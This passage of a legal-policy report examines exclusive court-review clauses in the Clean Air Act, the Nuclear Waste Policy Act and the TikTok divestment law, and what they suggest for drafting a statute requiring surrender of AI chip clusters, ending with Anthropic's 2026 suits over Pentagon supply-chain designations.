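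Two rounds of later litigation by the refineries have done little to clarify the test, because neither required judges to apply it to a different kind of decision. The Fifth Circuit ruled again in the original dispute on 7 August 2025, but the Supreme Court had already decided where those cases belonged. Calumet had filed another suit in the Fifth Circuit in January 2025 over a later denial. EPA replaced that denial with a new decision, and the court dismissed the suit in January 2026 at Calumet's request, as Bloomberg Law's *Small Refinery Abandons Challenge to EPA Renewable Fuel Orders* (2026) reports.

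### How long the disputes lasted

| | *Calumet* | *Oklahoma* |
|---|---|---|
| Petition by Calumet or Oklahoma | First week of May 2022 | 2 March 2023 |
| Regional court grants a stay | 27 January 2023 | 27 July 2023 |
| Regional court decides where the case belongs | 22 November 2023 | 27 February 2024 |
| Supreme Court settles the question | 18 June 2025 | 18 June 2025 |
| Time from petition to settlement | About 1,140 days | 839 days |

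The shorter dispute lasted about seven times the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for consolidating chips. In each case, more than half the time passed after the regional court ruled, while the losing side took the question to the Supreme Court. A chip case would probably move faster, because the justices can hear urgent cases within weeks. They decided the TikTok case in January 2025, within a month of agreeing to hear it.

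A dispute over the right court does not in itself delay the government, since the order can remain in force during the dispute. But in both of these disputes, the regional court suspended EPA's action before it was settled whether that court could hear the case. The Fifth Circuit paused some of the refineries' obligations, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Calumet Shreveport Refining, L.L.C. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2023). The Supreme Court later held that the case belonged in a different court.

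In *State of Utah v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2023), the Tenth Circuit stayed EPA's rejections of Oklahoma's and Utah's plans. EPA may not impose a federal plan on a state until it has rejected the state's own plan, so the stay also blocked the federal plan in both states. Seven months later, the same court decided that it should not be hearing the cases.

The litigation had settled only which court should hear the challenges. In October 2024, about 20 months after EPA rejected the state plans, no court had ruled on whether the rejections were lawful, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Supreme Court Will Consider Decisions about Interstate Air Pollution Protections*. For the refineries, the choice of court may not have changed the outcome much. In *Sinclair Wyoming Refining Co. v. EPA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit threw out most of the same denials almost a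 year before the Supreme Court ruled that challenges to them belonged there.

### *Ohio v. EPA* and stays in the right court

Challengers can win a stay even when everyone agrees on the court. After rejecting the state plans, EPA issued a single federal plan for 23 states. Ohio, Indiana, West Virginia and several companies and industry groups challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, which refused to suspend it. They asked the Supreme Court for a stay on 13 October 2023, and the justices granted it by five votes to four on 27 June 2024, after hearing argument that February, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The D.C. Circuit had not yet decided whether the plan was lawful.

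The stay came 258 days after the request. Chip owners who had to wait that long for relief from a surrender order would have handed over their hardware months earlier. But the named court could act much sooner, and section 307(b) would not have stopped the D.C. Circuit from suspending the plan in the first week.

The majority's reasons show how cases in regional courts can weaken a national rule. EPA had chosen its pollution controls on the assumption that all the covered states would take part. By the time the justices ruled, regional courts had suspended EPA's rejection of several state plans, which took those states out of the federal plan. Gorsuch, writing for the majority, thought that EPA had probably acted arbitrarily because it had not adequately explained why the plan still made sense for the remaining states. E&E News' *Supreme Court blocks EPA smog control plan* called the challengers'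 strategy a "one-two punch" because they first attacked the rejections around the country, then the national plan in Washington.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by three other justices. She objected that the Court was granting emergency relief "in a fact-intensive and highly technical case" without fully examining the law or the record, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Blocks EPA ‘Good Neighbor’ Ozone Emission Rule*.

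Chip owners could try the same strategy if their cases were split between courts. The agency might justify its threshold by arguing that the treaty would work only if nearly every cluster were subject to inspection. If regional courts then suspended several hundred removal orders, a cloud company could argue to the D.C. Circuit that the agency's reasoning no longer fit the facts.

### Two kinds of chip order under the test

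If Congress copied section 307(b) into a chip statute, the right court would depend on how the agency ran the programme.

Suppose the agency issued a rule requiring every owner of a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to declare the cluster and move it to an approved facility. The rule would apply nationwide on its face, so challenges to it would go to the D.C. Circuit. This would be true even if most of the hardware were in a few states, because the test is where the rule formally applies.

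An emergency order limited to certain states would be harder to classify. For example, the agency might begin with the largest data centres in Virginia, Texas and Oregon. In *Calumet*, the Court left open whether an action that formally covers only part of the country can ever count as nationally applicable.

Suppose instead that the agency sent thousands of removal orders, each telling an owner which servers to remove and where to take them. Each order would be a separate local action, even if the agency published them all in one notice. The D.C. Circuit would hear a challenge only if a nationwide determination was the main reason for the order and the agency had published a finding to that effect.

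For many owners, the right court would depend on how the agency explained its order. The agency might state that any cluster above the threshold is dangerous, that this one has 400 H100-equivalents, and that nothing about the site justifies an exception. That order resembles the refinery denials and would probably belong in the D.C. Circuit. In another case, the agency might spend several pages on the network between two buildings to explain why their servers form a single cluster. That order looks more like the rejection of a state plan, so the owner could sue in its regional court.

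The small owners with the best factual arguments would therefore tend to go to regional courts, while owners who objected to the threshold itself would go to Washington. Many owners would make both arguments and could plausibly file in either court. The regional courts could then disagree over which court should hear challenges to identical orders, as they did over the state plans. If one regional court suspended the orders in its region, owners elsewhere would have reason to ask their courts to do the same.

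The agency could avoid much of this by issuing a general rule instead of relying on individual orders. But it would probably still need some individual decisions, because owners will disagree about whether the rule covers them and someone has to tell them where to send the chips.

### Wording that would avoid the dispute

The simplest remedy is to leave out the distinction between national and local actions. A chip statute could provide:

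> A person may challenge a rule, order or other action that the agency takes, or purports to take, under this Act only in the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, regardless of where the chips are or why the agency acted.

The phrase "or purports to take" deals with the problem in *Adamo*, because an owner who argued that an order was not the kind Congress authorised would have to do so in the D.C. Circuit. The last clause removes the question that took the refineries three years to settle. If Congress also wanted to bar enforcement defences, it would need a separate sentence that covered the same actions in the same words.

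The drawback is that one court of appeals might receive thousands of disputes over chip counts and network cables. Appeals judges do not hear witnesses, so the agency would have to hold some kind of hearing first, which could cause delays like those in the price-control protests. Owners far from Washington would also face higher costs, which was part of Powell's concern in 1978.

Congress could instead send every challenge to a general rule to the D.C. Circuit and every challenge to an order for a single site to the regional court of appeals. This amounts to section 307(b) without the exception, one of the options the Congressional Research Service lists for Congress. But regional courts could reach different conclusions on a question of national importance. The statute could limit that risk by preventing owners from attacking the general rule in a case about a single site.

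The Congressional Research Service also suggests letting the agency decide conclusively whether a decision has nationwide scope. This would end most disputes about the right court, but it would also let the agency choose its judges. A court already worried about private property might be suspicious of that power. A third option is a numerical test, such as the number of states an action covers. For chips, cluster size might work better. Orders for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents could go to the D.C. Circuit and the rest to regional courts, but an owner near that threshold would have a reason to dispute the count.

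Any version with more than one court needs a rule for cases filed in the wrong one. Congress could require the first court to transfer a misfiled petition within a few days without suspending the order in the meantime. The owner would keep its original filing date and could ask the right court for a stay as soon as the case arrived. Section 307(b) contains no such rule, so the Fifth Circuit was able to suspend obligations in a case that belonged in the D.C. Circuit.

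## The Nuclear Waste Policy Act and review in the courts of appeals

Under the Clean Air Act, the right court can depend on the agency's reasons for its decision. Congress wrote a simpler rule for nuclear waste that lets challengers choose between two courts of appeals. The rule still led to years of litigation because Congress put it in only one part of the statute.

The *Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982* became law on 7 January 1983. It directed the Department of Energy to develop an underground repository for spent fuel from nuclear power plants and to begin disposing of the fuel by 31 January 1998. No repository has opened, and most of the fuel is still at the plants.

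### What section 119 provides

Section 119 of the Act, found in the U.S. Code at 42 U.S.C. 10139, gives the federal courts of appeals "original and exclusive jurisdiction" over six kinds of case, subject only to review by the Supreme Court:

- challenges to final decisions of the Secretary of Energy, the President or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear facilities
- complaints that any of them failed to make a required decision
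- claims that a decision was unconstitutional
- challenges to an environmental impact statement, or to the lack of one
- challenges to certain shorter environmental assessments
- challenges to research and development under Title II of the Act

Challengers may sue in the circuit where they live or have their principal office, or in the D.C. Circuit. The section keeps these cases out of the district courts but does not send them all to one court of appeals. Under a chip statute with the same wording, a cloud company in Seattle could choose between the Ninth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit, and a university in Texas could choose between the Fifth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit.

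This choice is easy to apply, but different circuits can rule differently. If parties challenge the same order in several circuits within ten days, a judicial panel picks one of those circuits at random under a general federal statute. This process would combine early suits against a single nationwide chip rule, but not suits against thousands of separate orders.

The filing deadline is 180 days, three times the period in most of the statutes described so far. If a challenger did not know of the decision, and a reasonable person would not have known, the 180 days run from when the challenger learned of it or should have. A similar exception in a chip statute would partly address Justice Powell's worry about small firms that never hear of a rule. But the draft treaty allows 120 days for consolidating chips, so an owner with 180 days to file could still do so after the date for handing them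 over.

Section 119 does not limit temporary relief, the arguments a challenger may make, or the defences a party may raise against enforcement. It will lapse when a repository receives a licence to accept waste.

### *Tennessee v. Herrington* and the words "under this part"

In April 1985 the department announced that it preferred a site in Tennessee for a storage facility that would back up the repository. The Act required the department to propose such a facility to Congress, which would decide whether to build it. Tennessee argued that the department should have consulted the state first, and on 20 August it sued in a federal district court.

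The department replied that only a court of appeals could hear the case. But section 119, as it appears in the U.S. Code, covers decisions "under this part". Section 119 is in Part A, on repositories, while the rules on backup storage are in Part C. Part C incorporates most of sections 115 to 118 from Part A, but not section 119.

District judge Thomas Wiseman took the words literally and kept the case. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tennessee v. Herrington* (1985), he also thought a district court was better placed to hear it, because the department's choice of sites had left no administrative record for an appeals court to review. On 7 February 1986, he barred the department from sending its proposal to Congress, which it had planned to do three days later. A Sixth Circuit panel refused the department's request to suspend the injunction.

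On 25 November, Judge Kennedy (1986), in *State of Tennessee v. John Herrington*, held that the district court had never had jurisdiction. She accepted that the phrase, on its face, referred only to Part A, but she found the Act unclear when read as a whole. She reasoned that Congress had wanted the storage proposal quickly, and that it would be odd if disputes over the same duty to consult went to a court of appeals when they concerned a repository but to a district court when they concerned storage. She also relied on the general principle that courts resolve such doubts in favour of the court of appeals, to avoid reviewing the same decision twice. On the merits, she held that the department did not have to consult Tennessee until Congress had authorised the facility.

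The injunction had lasted 291 days, although the judge who issued it had no power to hear the case. Tennessee had protected itself by filing a second suit in the Sixth Circuit before the 180-day deadline, and a cautious chip owner would do the same. Congress cancelled the proposal in December 1987, so the facility was never built in Tennessee.

Wiseman's reading fits the text better, but Kennedy's is probably closer to what Congress wanted. Judges today tend to give more weight to the text, so the sponsors of a chip statute should not count on a court to fill a similar gap.

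### Contract claims in another court

The same gap caused a longer dispute over money. Section 302, in Title III of the Act, required the department to sign contracts with the companies that run nuclear plants. Under these contracts, the companies would pay fees and the department would start disposing of their fuel by the 1998 deadline. The companies had little choice, because the NRC could not issue or renew a plant's licence unless its operator had signed a contract or was negotiating one.

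In 1995 the department announced that it had no duty to take the fuel until it had a facility to put it in. Utilities and states challenged this in the D.C. Circuit under section 119, and the court ruled in 1996 that the duty was unconditional. The department then pointed to a contract clause that excused "unavoidable" delays. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit ordered the department not to use the lack of a facility as an excuse, but left the utilities to seek compensation under their contracts.

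Utilities sued for damages in the Court of Federal Claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Contract Liability Arising from the Nuclear Waste Policy Act (NWPA) of 1982* describes that court's opposite rulings on section 119. In 2005 the court dismissed a utility's suit, holding that section 119 gave such disputes to the courts of appeals. The Federal Circuit, which hears its appeals, reversed that decision in 2006. On 31 October 2006, the Court of Federal Claims held in *Nebraska Public Power District v. The United States* that the D.C. Circuit had exceeded its powers under section 119 and that its 1997 order was void.

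The Federal Circuit reversed again on 12 January 2010, by 11 votes to 1. Judge Bryson (2010), in *Nebraska Public Power District v. United States*, traced the problem to how the House of Representatives assembled the Act. Two earlier bills had placed the contract rules in the same division as the review clause. When the House combined the bills, it moved the contract rules to Title III without explanation and left the review clause as it was. Bryson agreed with the D.C. Circuit that the separation was "pure happenstance".

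He divided the work so that the D.C. Circuit could say what the statute required and the Court of Federal Claims would decide whether the government had broken a contract and what it owed. Judge Arthur Gajarsa, the only dissenter, objected that the D.C. Circuit had exceeded its role by barring the government from using a particular contract defence. Bryson answered that the department could not use a contract clause to escape a duty Congress had imposed. Gajarsa had a point, since the clause dealt expressly with liability for damages, but his view would have let the department reopen a question it had already lost.

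The government had also changed its position. In the Tennessee case, it argued that section 119 covered every dispute under the Act, but two decades later it argued that the section did not cover the contract rules. When a review clause is unclear, a party that dislikes a ruling can challenge the court's jurisdiction.

The 2010 decision did not end the argument over the clause. Two judges in the majority suggested that the government might still use it to resist paying damages, as opposed to some other remedy. Judge Rader (2013) later rejected what he called "the latest in a line of attempts" to raise the defence. By the end of 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service, utilities had filed about 78 suits and the government's liability had passed $2 billion.

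Chip owners would probably have two kinds of claim as well. A cloud company might ask the D.C. Circuit to strike down a surrender order and later ask the Court of Federal Claims for the value of its hardware. If the D.C. Circuit had already ruled that the statute required payment at the pre-treaty price, the government might try to reopen that question in the Court of Federal Claims. Congress could prevent this by making the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute binding there.

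### Yucca Mountain in the courts, Congress and the agencies

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only candidate site for the repository. Nevada fought the project for decades.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1987 | Congress drops the other candidate sites |
| May 1995 | The Department of Energy forecasts that it cannot accept waste at a repository before 2010 |
| January 1998 | The deadline for starting disposal passes |
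| July 2002 | Congress approves the site over Nevada's objection |
| July 2004 | In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit strikes down part of the radiation standard |
| June 2008 | The department applies to the NRC for a licence |
| October 2008 | EPA issues a new standard |
| March 2010 | The department asks to withdraw its application |
| October 2010 | The NRC stops work on the application |
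| August 2012 | The D.C. Circuit puts a suit against the NRC on hold so that Congress can act |
| August 2013 | In *In re Aiken County*, the D.C. Circuit orders the NRC to resume |
| January 2015 | NRC staff finish their safety report, but the licensing hearing stays suspended |

The 2004 case was the project's most serious defeat in court. EPA had required the repository to meet its radiation limit for only 10,000 years. Congress had told the agency to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which had concluded that the greatest exposure might come much later. The D.C. Circuit therefore threw out the 10,000-year cut-off, and EPA's new standard covered a million years. In the same decision, the court rejected Nevada's claim that Congress's choice of the site was unconstitutional.

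*Aiken County* was a suit to speed up the Yucca Mountain project, which President Obama's administration had decided to abandon. South Carolina and Washington were among the plaintiffs that sued after the NRC stopped work (Nuclear News, 2013). Cane notes in a summary of the case, *In re Aiken County*, that the Act gave the NRC at most four years to decide on a licence. The agency still had about $11.1 million to spend on the review, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. After waiting a year for Congress to act, the D.C. Circuit held in *In re Aiken County* (2013) that the agency was "simply flouting the law". The money was enough for the safety report but not for a full licensing hearing, and Congress did not provide more.

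### How much of the delay came from the courts

The courts caused only a small part of the delay, which has reached almost 29 years since the 1998 deadline. EPA took 51 months to replace the standard that the D.C. Circuit struck down in 2004, so that ruling might account for up to about four years. The true figure is probably lower, because the department applied for its licence before the new standard was ready and had already missed earlier targets for reasons of its own.

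Most of the remaining delay came from the agencies and Congress. Nine years before the 2004 ruling, the department already expected a delay of at least 12 years. After 2010, the administration gave up the site and Congress stopped paying for it. The Supreme Court has since blamed Nevada's objections and the "(not coincidental) lack of appropriated funds" for the slow progress. Fear of lawsuits may also have made the agencies slower and more careful, an effect that would not be visible in the dates. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* reported that the country had more than 90,000 metric tons of the waste and no current plan for a permanent repository.

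An exclusive-review provision would not help a chip programme with delays of this kind. If Congress ordered small labs to move their servers but did not pay for secure space to hold them, the programme would miss its deadline even if nobody sued. But litigation could cause a larger share of the delay for chips, because many owners would sue to keep them, whereas utilities sued because the government would not take their fuel.

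### *NRC v. Texas* and who may sue

A recent dispute over temporary storage shows how much can depend on one word in a review statute. In September 2021, the NRC licensed a private company to store spent fuel in West Texas. The State of Texas and Fasken Land and Minerals, a local ranching and oil business, sued in the Fifth Circuit. They argued that the agency had no authority to license private storage away from a power plant.

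The NRC had acted under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so Section 119 did not govern the case. The Hobbs Act, a 1950 statute that covers several agencies, governs challenges to the NRC's licensing decisions. It allows a "party aggrieved" by an order to petition a court of appeals within 60 days and gives that party the same choice between the home circuit and the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the NRC's power to license such storage in 2004. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in 2023 and cancelled the licence.

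On 18 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit, 6–3, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, contrasted "party" with "person", the broader word in the APA. He held that the only parties to a licensing proceeding are the applicant and anyone the NRC has admitted to it. Texas had only submitted comments. Fasken had asked to take part, but the NRC had refused and the D.C. Circuit had upheld the refusal. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought that Fasken had met the statute's test and that the NRC should have admitted it.

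The Fifth Circuit had relied on the older idea that a court may stop an agency from acting entirely outside its powers even if no review statute applies. Kavanaugh kept this route very narrow, open only when an agency does something that a statute specifically forbids, and normally closed if Congress has provided another adequate way to reach a court. He quoted an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. The Court did not decide whether the licence was lawful, though the NRC had granted it almost four years earlier.

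If a chip statute allowed only a "party aggrieved" to sue, an owner who received a surrender order would almost certainly qualify. A bank that had lent money against the chips might not, unless the agency had admitted it to the proceeding. If the agency issued a general rule instead, submitting comments might be enough to make someone a party, a possibility the Court left open. Congress could let more people sue by writing "person aggrieved", or exclude most lenders and customers by writing "party aggrieved" and restricting who may take part in the proceeding.

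The ruling would also make it harder for a lab to sue after missing the deadline. The lab could not get around the deadline by arguing that the agency had misread the definition of a cluster, because that is an ordinary dispute about statutory authority. It would have a better argument if the statute flatly prohibited destroying chips in an approved facility and the agency ordered their destruction anyway. Even then, it would have to explain why the normal route for review had been inadequate.

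### Wording that covers the whole statute

If Congress limits a review clause to one part of a statute, people can sue in other courts over actions taken under the other parts. A chip statute would probably have separate parts on surrender, inspection, compensation and penalties. If the clause were in the surrender part and covered only decisions "under this part", an owner could challenge an inspection demand in a district court. The judge might then suspend the inspection, which could delay the surrender if the agency had to inspect the servers before moving them.

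A clause covering every action "under this Act" would prevent this as well as the disputes seen under the Clean Air Act. It should also cover the terms of any contract the Act requires and actions by any federal agency or officer. Section 119 names the Secretary of Energy, the President and the NRC but not EPA, which sets the radiation standards. A chip programme might also involve several departments. Drafters would need to recheck the clause whenever Congress moved a section or added chip rules in another law.

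A broad exclusive-review provision also carries a risk, because a court may read it as taking away claims for money too, as the 2005 dismissal shows. A chip statute should therefore state that owners can still seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims.

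## TikTok's forced sale, with and without a single court

The 2024 law that required the sale of TikTok's US business sent challenges under any part of the statute to one court, through a review clause of the kind the Nuclear Waste Policy Act lacked. When President Trump tried to force TikTok out of the US market in 2020, most challengers could sue in district courts around the country. The government lost in 2020 and won under the 2024 law, but other things had changed besides the court.

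### The 2020 orders

TikTok is a short-video app that had about 170 million US users by 2024. US officials feared that China's government could use ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, to collect data on Americans or manipulate what they watched. On 6 August 2020 Trump signed one executive order against TikTok and another against WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app. Each banned "transactions" with the app's owner, starting 45 days later, and left the Secretary of Commerce to specify which ones. He published his lists on 18 September, two days before the WeChat ban was due to begin.

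Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign dealings after declaring a national emergency. IEEPA does not require challenges to be filed in a particular court, so the companies' users and TikTok sued in ordinary district courts.

| District court | Challenger | Injunction | What the judge blocked | Days after the order |
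|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of California | WeChat users | 19 September 2020 | The WeChat ban | 44 |
| District of Columbia | TikTok and ByteDance | 27 September 2020 | The ban on TikTok in app stores | 52 |
| Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Three TikTok creators | 30 October 2020 | All the TikTok prohibitions | 85 |
| District of Columbia | TikTok and ByteDance | 7 December 2020 | The remaining TikTok prohibitions | 123 |

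None of the prohibitions ever took effect. In the first round, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), TikTok sued on 18 September and asked for an injunction five days later. Judge Carl Nichols heard argument on 27 September and blocked the app-store ban that day, hours before it was due to start at 11:59 p.m.

A day earlier, a judge in Philadelphia had refused to block the same ban. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that the creators who sued had not shown that the ban would cause them irreparable harm. The two rulings did not strictly conflict, because TikTok had its own evidence of harm. But the government had to win every case to start the ban on time. The creators then filed a new motion and won a broader injunction in October.

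The government appealed, but the Commerce Department announced in November that the TikTok prohibitions would not take effect for the time being. President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided whether they were lawful.

### A sale order that went straight to the D.C. Circuit

On 14 August 2020, Trump had also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations. He acted on a referral from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agency heads that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. The statute governing that committee already allowed challenges only in the D.C. Circuit, where TikTok sued.

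The court never ruled on that challenge. The committee moved the deadline for the sale from 12 to 27 November and then to 4 December. In February 2021 the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold at the parties' request so they could negotiate. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls with officials over the next two years, but the Biden administration concluded that only a sale would remove the risk.

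Challenges to this order could go to only one court from the start, yet ByteDance still owned TikTok more than three years later. Giving one court exclusive review does little to speed up a case when neither side is pressing for a decision.

### The review clause in the 2024 Act

Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 24 April 2024, as part of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–50* (2024). The Act made it unlawful for app stores and internet hosting companies to carry TikTok after 270 days unless ByteDance had sold it. A company that broke the ban could owe up to $5,000 for each US user it had served, so the theoretical maximum for an app store that served all 170 million users was $850 billion.

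Section 3 contains the review clause, which has three main parts:

- Only the D.C. Circuit may hear a challenge to the Act or to "any action, finding, or determination" under it.
- Anyone challenging the Act itself had 165 days from enactment to file.
- Anyone challenging an action, finding or determination has 90 days from its date.

The clause uses only two of the five devices, a named court and a filing deadline. It does not limit a challenger's arguments or the court's power to grant temporary relief, and it does not expressly bar defences in enforcement suits. The Attorney General would have to sue violators in a district court, where an app store might argue that the Act was unconstitutional. The government could reply that this defence was a "challenge" and belonged in the D.C. Circuit, much as the parties in the Mountain Valley case disputed the word "claim". No court seems to have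 settled the question.

The filing deadline made little difference. TikTok filed its *Petition for Review of Constitutionality* (2024) on 7 May, 13 days after Biden signed the Act. FDD Action (2024), an advocacy group, calculated that the 165 days ended on 6 October. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and others filed a similar challenge the next day. They were probably still in time, because 6 October was a Sunday and courts usually extend such deadlines to Monday. But the D.C. Circuit decided the earlier petitions without Kennedy's case, which the parties had not yet briefed in December, according to TikTok's *Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024).

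### How the 270 days made room for the courts

| Date | Event | Days after TikTok filed | Days after the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2024 | TikTok files its petition | 0 | 13 |
| 16 September 2024 | The D.C. Circuit hears argument | 132 | 145 |
| 6 December 2024 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the Act | 213 | 226 |
| 16 December 2024 | TikTok and its users go to the Supreme Court | 223 | 236 |
| 10 January 2025 | The Supreme Court hears argument | 248 | 261 |
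| 17 January 2025 | The Supreme Court upholds the Act | 255 | 268 |
| 19 January 2025 | The prohibitions take effect | 257 | 270 |

Ten days after TikTok filed, both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to speed up the case so that the loser could still reach the Supreme Court before the ban began on 19 January. The 213 days therefore reflect how long the parties thought they could spare, and the court might have ruled faster if it had needed to. The Supreme Court took only 32 days, but it warned in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that the short time was a reason to read its ruling narrowly.

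A shorter compliance period could have disrupted the plan. The version of the *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* that the House passed in March 2024 allowed 180 days. If Biden had signed that version on the date he signed the final one, the ban would have begun on 21 October, five weeks after the oral argument and 46 days before the D.C. Circuit ruled. The judges would have had to hurry or consider suspending the Act.

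Because the Act allowed 270 days for compliance, nobody had an urgent reason to ask for temporary relief until the D.C. Circuit had rejected the challenge. TikTok then requested an injunction while it went to the Supreme Court. The D.C. Circuit refused on 13 December, pointing out that Congress had set "a firm 270-day clock" and that the court had unanimously upheld the Act. The long compliance period thus had much of the effect of a ban on temporary relief, without the constitutional objections that such a ban invites.

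The timetable for chips would leave much less time for litigation. If the 120 days in the draft treaty had started when Biden signed the Act, they would have run out 25 days before the D.C. Circuit heard argument. The staged alternative's 10-day first stage would have ended before TikTok filed its challenge. Congress could allow more time by passing a chip statute several months before the treaty took effect and letting owners challenge it at once.

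The D.C. Circuit could also work quickly because it did not need a trial. The Act required the parties to present their evidence to an appeals court first, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and they attached sworn statements to their briefs. The judges found no dispute over "essential facts". The government also filed classified evidence that TikTok could not see, but the court avoided a dispute over it by relying only on the public record. A cloud company's constitutional challenge to a chip statute could probably proceed the same way, but a lab's dispute over its chip count would depend on facts.

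### Congress's authority and other changes since 2020

The most important change was that Congress had authorised the ban. IEEPA does not let a president regulate, even indirectly, personal communications or trade in "informational materials" such as films and photographs. The judges in Washington and Philadelphia thought the 2020 prohibitions probably exceeded Trump's powers under IEEPA. Because Congress named TikTok and ByteDance in the 2024 Act, challengers could no longer make that argument or claim that an agency had acted arbitrarily.

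The challengers had only constitutional claims left. In the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), Judge Douglas Ginsburg rejected their First Amendment claims and TikTok's further claims that Congress had denied it equal protection, punished it without a trial and taken its property.

A single court in 2020 might well have ruled against the government too. Nichols, whom Trump had appointed the year before, accepted the IEEPA argument, and nothing about the D.C. Circuit suggests its judges would have found it much weaker. The government therefore probably won the second time mainly because it had authority from Congress.

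The WeChat case fits this explanation less well. Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the First Amendment in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), and Congress cannot override the First Amendment by statute. For many Chinese speakers in the United States, WeChat was the only practical way to reach relatives, customers or, in one plaintiff's case, mental-health patients. But a law like the 2024 Act would have given the government a stronger defence. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to Congress's classified briefings and the years of failed negotiations. It also stressed that ByteDance could keep the app running by selling it, an option the WeChat order did not offer.

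The single-court clause affected the speed of the case more than its outcome. ByteDance and TikTok, a group of eight creators, and an organisation called Based Politics filed separate petitions, which the D.C. Circuit combined. Without the clause, the creators could have sued in their home districts, and one sympathetic judge might have blocked the Act before January. Even without an injunction, the extra layer of appeal would have left little time to spare in the 270 days.

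The TikTok rulings would help the government defend a chip statute's single-court procedure more than the surrender order itself. Ginsburg rejected the takings claim partly because TikTok had other options, such as selling part of its business. He described the Act as requiring "a sale, not a confiscation". A university ordered to hand over its servers would have no such choice, and courts treat physical seizure as a separate and simpler kind of taking.

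### A year of extensions after the government won

After the Supreme Court ruled, no court order prevented the government from enforcing the Act. Biden, who had three days left in office, said he would not enforce it (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok shut down in the United States on the night of 18 January and came back the next day. Apple and Google did not restore it to their app stores until 13 February, after receiving written assurances from the new Attorney General.

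Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, now wanted to save it. Before taking office he had asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban, a request that the justices did not mention in their ruling, according to the Free Speech Center's *TikTok v. Garland*. As president, he suspended enforcement five times:

- on 20 January 2025, until 5 April
- on 4 April, until 19 June
- on 19 June, until 17 September
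- on 16 September, until 16 December
- on 25 September, until 23 January 2026, when he also found that a proposed deal met the Act's conditions for a sale

The Act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, to 19 April 2025 at the latest. To grant it, the President had to certify to Congress that the parties had made significant progress and signed binding agreements. Trump did not certify this and instead told the Attorney General not to enforce the Act.

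The deal closed on 22 January 2026 and moved TikTok's US business into a new joint venture. Masnick, Bode and Gellis note in *Bytedance stories* that ByteDance kept a 19.9 percent stake. That is just below the 20 percent at which the Act treats a company as under foreign control.

The whole court case lasted 255 days, and the sale came 368 days after the ban formally took effect. That year went to finding buyers, agreeing terms and satisfying Beijing, whose export restrictions the D.C. Circuit had identified as one of the main obstacles to a sale. Trump's orders let ByteDance take that time without losing the US market.

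The review clause may even have protected the delay from legal challenge. If Trump's finding of 25 September counted as a "determination", opponents of the deal had to challenge it by 24 December, about four weeks before the deal closed. They would also have had to show that the finding injured them, which is difficult for people who only want the government to enforce a law.

A president could suspend chip orders in the same way, for instance if large cloud companies asked for more time or relations with China worsened. Congress could make it harder for a president to abandon the programme by letting others, such as states, sue to enforce the orders, but this would bring back some of the litigation that an exclusive-review provision is meant to reduce.

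## Anthropic's parallel suits over the Pentagon's supply-chain designations

The speed of the TikTok cases in the district courts and the D.C. Circuit is hard to compare because they were years apart and under different laws. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used both routes at once after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Congress had sent challenges under one statute to the D.C. Circuit alone, while the other allowed them in an ordinary district court. Anthropic filed suit in both courts on 9 March 2026.

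### One quarrel, two statutes

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War), told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the clause, but Amodei refused.

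In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon sent two designation letters. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one letter relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, a 2011 statute about the military's own supply chain. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies to procurement across the government.

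The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains how the 2018 Act works. An agency head may take "covered procurement actions", such as barring a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts. The agency head must first determine in writing that the action is necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Before making that determination, the agency head must normally notify the supplier and let it respond. If national security is urgently at stake, the agency head may act first and hear the supplier afterwards.

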